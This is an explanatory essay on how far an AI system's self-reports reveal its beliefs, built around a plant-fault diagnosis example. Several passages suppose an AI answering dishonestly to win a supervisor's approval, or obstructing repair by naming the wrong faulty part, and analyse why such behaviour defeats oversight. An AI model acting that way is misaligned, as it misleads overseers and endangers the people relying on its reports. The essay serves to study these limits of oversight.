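# Self-reports as evidence about an AI system's beliefs, and the limits of learning beliefs from them

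## Beliefs, reports and what an overseer can do with them

A self-report is any output in which an AI system states what it believes, how confident it is, or what it would believe if it learned something. People who supervise AI systems have reason to want such reports, because asking a system is easier than working out its beliefs from its behaviour or from the numbers inside it. Deciding how far to trust the answer is harder. Philosophers and logicians worked on parts of that question (what a belief is, how beliefs should change, what "if" means) long before AI systems existed.

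We will use one example throughout. An AI system monitors a plant, and an alarm goes off. Exactly one fault caused it, in a sensor, a valve or a pump. The overseer is whoever asks the system what it believes and acts on the answer, in this case a shift engineer. She asks the system which fault it believes caused the alarm, because if she gets the cause wrong, she may send a technician to the wrong end of the building or shut down a line when only a sensor is broken.

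An overseer asks an AI system a question because she cannot determine the answer herself. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable latent for an agent that does not observe it directly, and describe two ways in which an AI system can know more about such a variable than the overseer. The system may have data that she lacks, or it may interpret the same data better. For example, a drone may stream every point from its laser range-finder to a human who cannot interpret them.

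Mathematics supplied real cases in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had put Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists accepted the result after checking that its version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages of prose. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, disputes the promoters' claim that the material solves half of the prize problem. An earlier OpenAI proof, on the equations of fluid flow, had a different problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led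 by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper published with it, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. The engineer has no equivalent of Lean for checking a valve, and if she cannot open the valve in time, she has little besides the system's answer.

### Four kinds of report

The answer could take any of these forms:

- a plain assertion: "The valve is faulty."
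- a self-ascription: "I believe the valve is faulty."
- a stated credence: "I am 70% confident that the valve is faulty."
- a conditional report: "If it is not the sensor, it is the valve."

Different facts make an assertion and a self-ascription true. The assertion that a valve is faulty is about the valve, so a technician can check it by opening the valve. The self-ascription "I believe the valve is faulty" is about the system, so it can be true even if the valve works and false even if the valve is broken. A system can also be sincerely wrong about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) offers one possible reason: standard post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, rewards accurate statements about external facts but not about the model itself. A self-ascription is more than an educated guess only if the system has introspective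 access, a causal route from the internal state to the report that does not run through evidence an outsider also has. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly requires that a model's claims about itself be accurate and arise from the process they describe.

A single inspection cannot refute a stated credence. If a system gives a 70% probability that a valve caused an alarm, and the pump turns out to be the cause, the system was not necessarily wrong, because it left 30% for other faults. The figure is also ambiguous, since it may express the system's own confidence or repeat a statistic from the maintenance records, where valves caused seven in ten alarms of this type.

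The conditional report is even odder, because if the sensor is at fault, nothing anyone finds in the plant will show whether the report was any good. The report also seems to describe a belief that the system does not have yet but would have after learning something. This is the idea behind the Ramsey test, under which one should accept "if A, then B" exactly when revising one's beliefs by A would lead one to accept B.

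### Belief sets and credences

To say what these reports reveal, one needs a picture of the state behind them. Two pictures are in common use.

Logicians who study belief change represent an agent by its belief set, which contains all the sentences it accepts and all their logical consequences. For example, suppose a system accepts that exactly one of these sentences is true: "the sensor is faulty" (S), "the valve is faulty" (V) and "the pump is faulty" (P). It also accepts not-S, because the sensor has passed its self-test. Its belief set then contains "V or P" but neither V nor not-V, so the system has no opinion yet about the valve. When a normal pressure trace comes in from the pump, the system accepts not-P, and V joins the set because it now follows. Logicians call this step an expansion, meaning that the agent adds a sentence and its consequences without giving anything up.

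Next a technician opens the valve and finds it sound. If the system just adds not-V, its belief set contains both V and not-V, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The system instead needs a revision, a change that adds the new sentence and keeps the set consistent while giving up as little as possible. It has to give up the sensor's clean self-test, the verdict on the pump, or the assumption of a single cause, and logic does not determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes a proposal by Peter Gärdenfors in which the agent ranks its beliefs by their value in inquiry and gives up the lowest-ranked first. An engineer would presumably want the single-cause assumption ranked near the top and the self-test near the bottom.

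Closure under consequence is a strong idealization, since nobody accepts everything that follows from what they accept. On the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading, which the same entry adopts, a belief set contains what an agent is *committed* to believing. A system that accepts not-S and not-P is committed to V, but it might still answer "I don't know" when the engineer asks about the valve, because it has not put the two together. That answer may be a fair description of what the system has worked out so far.

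A belief set cannot record that a system is 70% confident in a claim. The other picture replaces acceptance with credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Suppose the system's credences are 0.2 that the fault is in the sensor, 0.7 that it is in the valve and 0.1 that it is in the pump. They sum to 1 because exactly one fault is present, and the credence in "valve or pump" is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

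A conditional credence is a credence on a supposition. The credence in V given not-S is the credence in "V and not-S" divided by the credence in not-S. Since there is only one fault, "V and not-S" is equivalent to V, so the conditional credence is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. It applies to the system as it is now, before anyone has touched the sensor.

Under conditionalization, an agent that learns evidence E replaces each credence with its old credence conditional on E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this rule into two steps. The agent sets its credence in every possibility that E excludes to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If the technician tests the sensor and finds it sound, the 0.2 credence in a sensor fault falls to zero and the others grow by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

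| Fault | Credence before | Credence once the sensor tests sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.2 | 0 |
| Valve | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| Pump | 0.1 | 0.125 |

The valve is still seven times as probable as the pump, as it should be, because a working sensor is equally compatible with either fault. The new credence in the valve also equals the old conditional credence. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates the rule with the idea that what an agent concludes on learning something should match what it concluded when it merely supposed it. So if we make two substantial assumptions, that the system conditionalizes and that its conditional reports express its conditional credences, those reports forecast how its credences will change.

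A threshold could connect the two pictures, with the system accepting a sentence when its credence is high enough, but this rule can make its beliefs inconsistent. In the plant example, if the system has no idea about the cause, its credence in each fault is one third, and its credence in each of not-S, not-V and not-P is two thirds. With a threshold of 0.65, it accepts all three, and so accepts that nothing is faulty while being certain that something is. With a higher threshold, the same problem arises for alarms with more possible causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many Bayesians regard the question of when a credence amounts to belief as secondary, or as one better dropped. An overseer can't set it aside when a system tells her "the valve is faulty" one night and "70%" the next, because she has to decide whether the two answers report the same state.

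### Three uses of a report

The engineer has her answer: "The valve is faulty." There are at least three different things she can do with it.

She can infer what the system believes, which she needs to do if she wants to know about the system itself, for instance whether it is hiding something or whether she should let it operate the valves itself next month. This inference is far from automatic. Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that asking a language model about its beliefs is not enough to learn them, because models hallucinate and even lie, and because a model probably does not decode its own internal representation before answering.

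She can update her own view of the plant by treating the system as an instrument, which, like a pressure gauge, needs no beliefs to be useful. The strength of her evidence depends on how regularly the answer "valve" goes with a faulty valve. If the system merely repeats the latest entry in the maintenance log, its answer is almost no evidence about what it believes, but it is still good evidence about the valve if the log is good. Conditionalization requires her to update on everything she has just learned and nothing more, which here is that the system answered "valve". If she conditionalized on V itself, her credence in a valve fault would jump to 1, with no allowance for the system being wrong.

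The engineer can also add the report to the system's own beliefs, or to a model of them that she keeps up to date. She might write the answer into the system's memory so that it starts the next shift from there, or enter each report in a file of the system's beliefs that she uses to predict what it will do overnight. Adding a plain assertion is ordinary expansion or revision, as in the case of the pressure trace. It is less clear what she should do with other kinds of report. "I believe the valve is faulty" is a sentence about the belief set, so adding it would put it inside the set it describes. "If it is not the sensor, it is the valve" describes how the set would change, and entering it beside the sentences about pumps and valves assumes that a rule for changing the file can be a line in the file. That assumption may be false, but the engineer could still treat the conditional report as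 evidence about the system or the plant, because neither use requires adding it to the file.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the system itself considers most probable, so it can have either property without the other. Friedl and colleagues define both terms formally.

Suppose the system has the same credences as before, with 0.7 on the valve, but the pump is the part that has failed. The system answers "the valve", which is honest but false. The technician wastes an hour, and the engineer has grounds to complain about the system's diagnosis but not its honesty.

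In a second case, the credences are the same and the pump is still broken, but the system gives a different answer. Last week a supervisor marked "pump" as the correct answer to a similar alarm. The system still thinks the valve is the most probable fault, but it answers "the pump" because it expects the supervisor to mark that as correct. This answer is true but dishonest. The engineer will be pleased with it, and anyone who checks answers only against the state of the plant will praise it and correct the honest answer, "the valve".

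*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes a third property from these two. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. The property missing in the wasted-hour case was being undeluded.

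The two definitions of honesty differ slightly. Suppose the system's credences are 0.4 that the valve is faulty, 0.35 that the pump is and 0.25 that the sensor is. Friedl and colleagues ask for the system's best guess, so by their definition "the valve" is the honest answer. But the system also thinks the valve is probably fine, so it would be strange to say it believes the valve is faulty. If it doesn't believe that, then asserting V without qualification is dishonest under the definition in *Truthful AI*. The definitions no longer conflict if the system can answer "40%", which is one reason to want reports that include probabilities.

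Honesty is in one way an easier standard to meet than accuracy. No system knows everything about the plant, so some false answers are unavoidable, but even a badly informed system can give its best guess. For the overseer, however, honesty is much harder to verify. She can check whether an answer was true by opening the valve, but to check whether it was honest she needs evidence of what the system believed, from a source other than that answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy, takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing puts it under direct pressure to lie, provided that the answer is consistent with its responses to related questions. This is sensible for simple facts such as the capital of France, but it judges one report by another, and the tester has reason to trust the second only if the model has no motive to mislead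 beyond the pressure that the tester removed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) presents methods that examine a model's internal workings as somewhat promising, since they can in some cases determine what the model assesses to be true. In other cases, researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, or whether it takes anything to be true, and the concept of honesty is then "operationally undefined", according to the same document.

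## What counts as a belief in a language model

A report of a belief can be accurate only if there is a belief for it to match. Suppose the system monitoring the plant is a language model, and the engineer questions it in two fresh conversations so that neither answer can influence the other. She asks "Is the valve faulty?" in one and "Is the valve in working order?" in the other. The model answers yes both times, although nothing in the plant has changed between the questions.

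What the model believes about the valve depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. Some identify belief with an internal representation, others with a pattern of dispositions, with whatever makes the best sense of a system's behaviour, or with a probability function recoverable from choices. The two "yes" answers look different under each account.

### Belief as an internal representation

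According to representationalists, a system believes that a valve is faulty if an internal state represents that proposition and plays the right part in what the system does. In a neural network, that state would be a pattern of numbers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes beliefs that persist when inactive, which a network would encode in its weights, from judgements active at a given moment, which would show up in its activations. A model's weights could encode the belief that valves of this type stick in cold weather, but only its activations could encode the judgement that this valve has stuck tonight.

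A theory of representation has to explain why a pattern of numbers stands for a faulty valve and not for something else. Chalmers writes that most theories appeal to information, use, or both. A state carries information about valve faults if it correlates with them under the relevant conditions. The system uses that state to represent a valve fault if the state causes behaviour that is appropriate when a valve is faulty.

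On this account, the two yeses alone don't show what the model believes. The model may have a single state that represents the valve as faulty, along with a habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests. In that case it believes the valve is faulty, and its second answer is wrong about its own belief. Or it may have one state tied to the words "valve faulty" and another tied to "valve in working order", but no state that represents the valve's condition. Chalmers describes an experiment that points to this second possibility. Researchers altered a middle layer of GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". What the researchers changed depended too much on wording to be a robust representation of where the tower stands.

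### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply to a state together with a way of decoding it, typically a probe. A probe is a small separate model that takes the language model's internal numbers as input and outputs whether the language model treats a sentence as true.

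Accuracy requires the decoded verdicts to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, such as the locations of large cities. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because people attribute beliefs to language models to explain why they perform so well, and true beliefs can explain that. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since bad training data could make a model reasonably wrong, but reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well. A state fails this test if it doesn't separate true from false sentences about cities even though the model answers questions about cities correctly, because something else must then account for the answers. A state may also pass without tracking truth, because the true sentences on any list of settled facts are also the ones that are easy to verify online, and the probe may have found ease of verification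 instead.

To be coherent, the decoded verdicts must be logically consistent or nearly so, and decoded credences must roughly obey the probability axioms. Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the verdict alone. The decoding should also extend to logical combinations, so that if it works for "the valve is faulty" and for "the pump is sound", it works for the two joined by "and". Theories of rational belief make the same demands, but there is a practical reason too. If a probe assigns 0.7 to "the valve is faulty" and 0.6 to "the valve is not faulty", nobody can say what the model's view is. That state fails. But many states that have nothing to do with belief would pass, as a little algebra shows. Let x be a sentence and B the claim that most people believe x. For any probability function Pr,

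Pr(x and B) + Pr(not-x or not-B) = 1,

because the second sentence is the negation of the first. A probe that tracks "true and widely believed" can therefore be just as coherent as one that tracks truth. The same two philosophers, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that probes trained for coherence alone usually learned to detect negations.

Uniformity requires one decoding scheme to work across subjects. Suppose a model marked truth along one direction in its activation space for sentences about cities, and along the opposite direction for sentences about numbers. Each scheme would work on its own subject, but the engineer couldn't use either to find out what the model believes about a valve. She can calibrate a probe only on questions whose answers she knows, but she wants to use it on others. Herrmann and Levinstein call this criterion pragmatic, and admit that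 it departs from some popular accounts of belief, since a model could track the truth piecemeal. They also cite weak evidence that current models fail it. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction of truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

A state could meet all these demands and still play no part in producing the model's output. The criterion of use excludes such states, because beliefs are supposed to guide action. Researchers can test for use by changing the state and observing the output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to say whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher shifts its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model switches to the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using the state, and if it still recommends the umbrella,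 the state appears unused. Such tests are harder for belief than for grammar, where changing singular to plural has an obvious effect on the next verb, because a belief's effect on the output depends on what else is happening in the system. A deceptive model, for instance, needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does.

Whether the model that answered yes twice has a belief depends on whether its decoded state is coherent, not on what it says. If the state marks the valve as faulty under both wordings, and the model relies on that state when it orders spare parts, Herrmann and Levinstein can credit the model with believing the valve is faulty. If the state changes with the wording, it is less like a belief. They leave open whether to add a criterion for how beliefs change over time, such as conditionalization, partly because philosophers agree less about such rules than about consistency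 at a single moment.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends what he calls a superficialist approach, which doesn't require examining a system's internal workings to decide what it believes. On this view, to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it would, for example to go to the fridge if one wants a beer, to say yes if someone asks, and to feel surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty. It doesn't matter whether a stored inner sentence produces these dispositions.

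Surprise is an experience, and a language model may not have experiences. Dispositionalists disagree about whether that matters for belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls dispositionalism "wide" if it includes dispositions to have experiences and "narrow" if it leaves them out, and notes that the narrow version is popular. A language model could satisfy the narrow version by what it says, concludes and does.

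A dispositionalist will say that the model that answers yes to both questions has some of the dispositions of someone who thinks the valve is faulty. It answers one question as that person would, and may also recommend sending a technician, but it answers the other as someone who trusted the valve would. On this view, once the engineer knows how the model responds in which circumstances, there is no further fact about what it really believes. People can have mixed dispositions too, as when an operator says he trusts a new pump but checks it every hour.

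*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This complication rarely comes up with people. For example, the question "Is the valve in working order?" may resemble a line on an inspection form, where the usual answer is yes. In that case the model's answer comes from a role prompted by the wording, and is weak evidence of how the model would act on the valve.

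### Interpretation and quasi-belief

Interpretivists also start from behaviour, but they assign beliefs and desires together. On Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Interpretivists can therefore explain an odd answer by attributing an odd desire. For example, the model may have no view about the valve but aim to agree with whoever is asking. The engineer can test this by asking "Is the pump faulty?", since a model with that aim should also say yes. If it says that the pump and the sensor are fine however she words the question, she would do better to conclude that it believes the valve is faulty and treat the odd yes as a lapse.

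Behaviour needs some stability before it can be interpreted. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is crucial whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Many people doubt that anything without a mind can believe things, however predictable it is. To set this doubt aside, Chalmers stipulates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. A language model can therefore quasi-believe that a valve is faulty whether or not it has any real beliefs. He thinks a model can be inconsistent and still have many quasi-beliefs, as long as it has a core of consistent behaviour. It may lack them in areas where it is too erratic, and the two yeses could be a sign of such an area.

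*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that the notion of quasi-belief groups together systems that are too different. One could say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desires to know more about the person typing, but the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel like one of degree, and someone eventually has to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. An engineer can probably leave that question open, because she wants to know what the attribution lets her predict. In ELIZA's case, she can predict little more than that it will ask another question.

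Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well attributing beliefs to language models predicts their answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For every case they asked sixteen questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, influences all sixteen answers. For any given action, a higher number either always makes it more likely or always makes it less likely. With the most capable language models, they could infer the number from some of the answers and use it to rank the rest correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons; guessing would get 50 per cent right. Their predictions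 were much less accurate for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder also varied the wording, presenting the same decision as a probability threshold, as a trade-off between two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt called the action a bet. Such effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder still think it useful to describe the weaker models as having degrees of belief, because the models' answers vary with the same hidden number in every framing, even if the models do not convert that number into decisions on a consistent scale. This is good evidence that a belief can survive rewording. But it covers only decisions about a single yes-or-no unknown, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every figure and still deny that the number is a belief.

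It may also matter what holds the belief. Chalmers argues that someone talking to a language model is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If so, the engineer has questioned two quasi-agents, one of which quasi-believes that the valve is faulty and the other that it works, and neither has contradicted itself. Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing conversations in this way. They had two models begin reasoning about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates from each beginning. About half the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which beginning the model had continued from.

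### Belief as what choices reveal

Decision theorists have an older and stricter way to get from behaviour to belief. In Leonard Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function P for which, with some utility function u, the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

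Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over the states s. (His axioms need many more states than three faults, so one should imagine the alarm alongside a long series of coin tosses.) On this account, P is what the agent believes. That there is only one such P depends on an assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, for instance that the system values a point as much when the valve has failed as when the pump has.

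Bets then measure credences. Suppose a bet gives the system r points if the valve is faulty and takes away 1 point if it is not. If the system's credence that the valve is faulty is p, its expected gain from accepting is pr − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). If it accepts at r = 1/2 and refuses at r = 1/3, its credence is between about 0.67 and 0.75.

In this theory, two acts are the same if they have the same consequence in every state, however they are worded. "A point if the valve is faulty" and "a point unless the valve is in working order" are therefore the same act. A model that values them differently lacks the consistent preferences the theorem requires, so strictly speaking it has no credence in a valve fault. By that standard, many people lack credences too. Smolin and Wilder's method is less strict because it allows some noise in how choices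 depend on degree of belief. Another response is that the wording carries information. Levinstein and Herrmann mention economists who defend human subjects this way, on the grounds that people learn something from how an experimenter phrases a question. For example, if the engineer asks whether the valve is in working order, that might suggest somebody has just serviced it.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that choices are a good way to learn what language models believe. It is unclear whether the models have preferences, nobody can pay them, and they might not care about money even if somebody could. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this objection somewhat, since hypothetical payoffs changed the choices of capable models in predictable ways. But a model could respond to payoffs because it is following the prompt, not because it wants anything.

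### Shanahan's argument

All these accounts allow for language models to have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model, one with no camera, search engine or other connection to the world, has none in the full sense. Such a model only computes which words are likely to follow other words. To have beliefs in the full sense, he argues, something must be able to tell truth from falsehood, which requires updating its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world. A bare model cannot do this. It contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does, and to say that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech. On this view, the two yeses are unsurprising, because different strings of words have different likely continuations.

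Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is optimized for with how it achieves it. An investor who cares only about profit still forms beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, a model trained only to predict the next word might do better if it kept track of what is true. Whether it does keep track is an empirical question, and it may not, since accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some environments.

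The reply answers Shanahan's claim that a mechanism for predicting words cannot be sensitive to truth, but it is a weaker answer to his point about updating. A model with fixed weights might have learned a lot about valves in training and still be unable to discover that this one has failed. But text in the prompt can be evidence, and Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation. The plant's system is also more than a bare model, because it receives sensor readings, and a normal pressure trace from the pump can change its answer. Shanahan's argument therefore does not show that the system has no beliefs, though it does give a reason to check whether the system's answers depend on the readings or only on how the question is phrased.

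### What a self-report would be

If beliefs are internal representations, a self-report is separate from the belief it describes. The model either has a state that represents the valve as faulty or it doesn't, and its reporting policy may describe that state accurately or inaccurately. If the state is missing, "I believe the valve is faulty" is false, however often the model repeats it. In principle, the engineer could check the report against the state. If beliefs are instead a probability function inferred from the system's choices, they are also separate from what the system says about them, and the report "I am 70% confident" is accurate if the system bets accordingly.

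On Schwitzgebel's account, the disposition to say "I believe the valve is faulty" is part of the belief itself. Suppose a model says this but then orders a new pump and leaves the valve in service. Its disposition to say this conflicts with its other dispositions, and the self-report is false if they outweigh it. For Schwitzgebel, no hidden state behind the dispositions settles which belief is real. An interpretivist also counts the report as one piece of behaviour among others, but can try to resolve the conflict by attributing a motive. If the model says "valve" only when a supervisor who favours that answer is on shift, the best interpretation may be that it believes the pump is faulty and wants the supervisor's approval.

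The accounts also disagree about what happens if developers train the model to say "I believe the valve is faulty" and change nothing else. A representationalist would say that the belief is unchanged and the report has become less reliable. A dispositionalist would say that the developers have changed a small part of the belief, and that the engineer now has to check whether the model's other dispositions, such as which part it orders, have changed too.

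## How far a report should change an overseer's mind

The system has told the engineer that the valve is faulty, and she wants to know how much more confident she should now be that it believes this. Let B be the claim that the system believes the valve is faulty, and R the event that it answers "valve". Bayes' rule gives the change in her odds:

Pr(B | R) / Pr(not-B | R) = [Pr(B) / Pr(not-B)] × [Pr(R | B) / Pr(R | not-B)].

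The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answer if the system has the belief divided by its probability if the system lacks it. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the answer should not change the overseer's mind, however confident it sounds.

### A worked example

Suppose the engineer gives B a probability of 0.5 before she asks. For simplicity, she counts the system as believing in whichever fault it considers most probable. She gives 0.7 to an honest policy, under which the system names that fault, and 0.3 to an agreeable policy, under which it names whatever fault she expects. Tonight she expects a valve fault, and the system can tell. Suppose also that policy and belief are independent. They can combine in four ways.

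| Most probable fault, for the system | Policy | Probability before | Answer | Probability after "valve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | Honest | 0.35 | "valve" | 0.54 |
| Valve | Agreeable | 0.15 | "valve" | 0.23 |
| Another part | Honest | 0.35 | another part | 0 |
| Another part | Agreeable | 0.15 | "valve" | 0.23 |

If the system has the belief, it answers "valve" under either policy. If it lacks the belief, it answers "valve" only under the agreeable policy, which has a probability of 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so the overseer's probability that the system has the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77.

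The same answer should lower her probability that the system is honest from 0.7 to 0.54, because an agreeable system was certain to answer "valve" and an honest one had only an even chance of doing so. She would have learned more from the unexpected answer, "pump", because she could then have concluded that the system was honest and did not believe the valve was at fault.

The system's answer is weaker evidence about the valve than about what the system believes. Suppose the overseer gives a valve fault a probability of 0.5, and the system comes to believe there is a fault with probability 0.9 if the valve is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. Suppose also that the system always answers "valve" when it believes there is a fault, and does so with probability 0.3 when it doesn't. The probability that it answers "valve" is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if the valve is faulty, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 =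 0.37 if it is sound. That answer raises the overseer's probability of a valve fault from 0.5 to about 0.72.

### Asking again

If the engineer asks the same question a hundred more times, in a fresh conversation each time, her probability for B should stay at 0.77. Three possibilities remain after the first answer, and under each the system will answer "valve" every time, so the likelihood ratio of each new answer is 1. If she mistakenly multiplied her odds by 3.3 for each new answer, she would reach 0.92 after the second answer and 0.97 after the third. Repetition helps when errors vary from one answer to the next, as when a system picks its words partly at random, but neither repetition nor asking a second copy of the same system helps against a policy that produces the same error each time.

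She needs a question that an honest system and an agreeable one would answer differently. For example, she could start a new conversation by saying she suspects the pump. If the system still answers "valve", it must be honest and believe the valve is faulty, and her probability for B goes to 1. If it now answers "pump", it must be agreeable, and her probability for B goes back to 0.5, where it was before she asked anything.

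This result is certain only because it considers just two policies. In practice, her remark might also change what the system believes, since an honest system could treat an experienced engineer's suspicion as evidence. Some policies are also hard to tell apart with any question she can grade. Friedl and colleagues describe an evaluation simulator, a system that gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct. It differs from an honest system only on questions where either the evaluator's best guess or the system's is wrong.

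### One answer, several explanations

The engineer may also be unsure what the system wants. Suppose she has ruled out the sensor, so the fault is in the valve or the pump. The system may want her to find the fault, or it may want the fault to go unrepaired, perhaps because its training rewarded it for keeping the line running.

| | Wants her to find the fault | Wants the fault to go unrepaired |
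|---|---|---|
| Believes it is the valve | "valve" | "pump" |
| Believes it is the pump | "pump" | "valve" |

A helpful system that believes the valve is faulty answers "valve", and so does an obstructive system that believes the pump is faulty. If the engineer considers both beliefs equally probable, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the system is helpful divided by the probability that it is obstructive. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the ratio is 2.3. If they are equal, the ratio is 1, and the answer should not change her mind. If she thinks the system is probably obstructive, the answer "valve" should make her less confident that it believes the valve is faulty.

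The system's other actions may not reveal what it believes. An obstructive system that believes the pump is faulty will also recommend sending the technician to the valve and will order valve parts. A report can also depend on something other than the system's beliefs and goals. A system might believe the pump is faulty and want the technician to find the fault, yet answer "valve" because its reporting policy repeats the latest entry in the maintenance log.

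Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind about goals. They were concerned with human preferences, but the result applies to any agent. They represent the agent's goal as a reward function, its behaviour as a rule that gives its action in every situation, and its reasoning as a "planner", which can be any function from rewards to behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. So even someone who could predict everything an agent did could not infer its goal from its behaviour alone.

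Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out that silly planner. An agent that always picks the best action according to some reward behaves exactly like an agent that always picks the worst action according to the opposite reward, and describing the second agent takes hardly any more words. They concede that the argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent that observation alone cannot supply. Knowing how developers build AI systems, for example, gives an engineer good reason to dismiss the idea that her system always picks the worst action for its goals.

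According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), an agent's world model can be inferred from its behaviour and goal, while older methods infer its goal from its behaviour and world model. An overseer who has only the behaviour lacks the goal needed for the first inference and the world model needed for the second.

### What behaviour shows when the goal is known

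Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the observer a much better starting point. They assume that an AI system has a world model, a set of causal mechanisms representing how it takes the world to work, and that it chooses whatever this model predicts will bring the most utility. The observer sees the system's inputs, its decisions and the resulting utility. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it. Even then, the observer often cannot tell what the system would do in a new environment.

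The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients belong to five equally common hidden types, two of which have a certain level of blood pressure. In the observed data, A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Two world models fit all the data. In one, A would help 80% of the new patients and B would help 20%. In the other, A would help 40% and B would help 80%. The system's choice for the new patients depends on which model it has, but its past decisions are the same either way.

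The gap arises because 60% of patients did not have that blood pressure in the data, so nobody has seen how they would respond at that pressure. The patients who had it and recovered under A make up 40% of the total, and A might help nobody else. Those who had it and recovered under B make up 20%, but B might also help all of the unobserved 60%, for a total of 80%. From the system's point of view, A's advantage could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and B's as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one's lowest possible advantage were above zero. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact for changes of this kind, meaning that whenever it rules out neither treatment, one can construct two world models that fit the data and favour different decisions.

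Watching the system in several environments narrows the range of possible models. But if the system learns only that blood pressure works differently in a new hospital, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. In any case, the observer cannot learn some beliefs from behaviour, such as whether the system considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. The observer can still put limits on how much harm the system believes its decisions cause.

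All of this assumes that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. If the system has its own goal, and the observer doesn't know how that goal relates to the measured utility, past behaviour places no limit on which decision the system will prefer in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues recover weak limits by assuming that when the doctors' measure of health is good, the system's own measure usually agrees with it. Friedl and colleagues note that this assumption covers only goals correlated with the intended one, and a system may have learned an uncorrelated goal.

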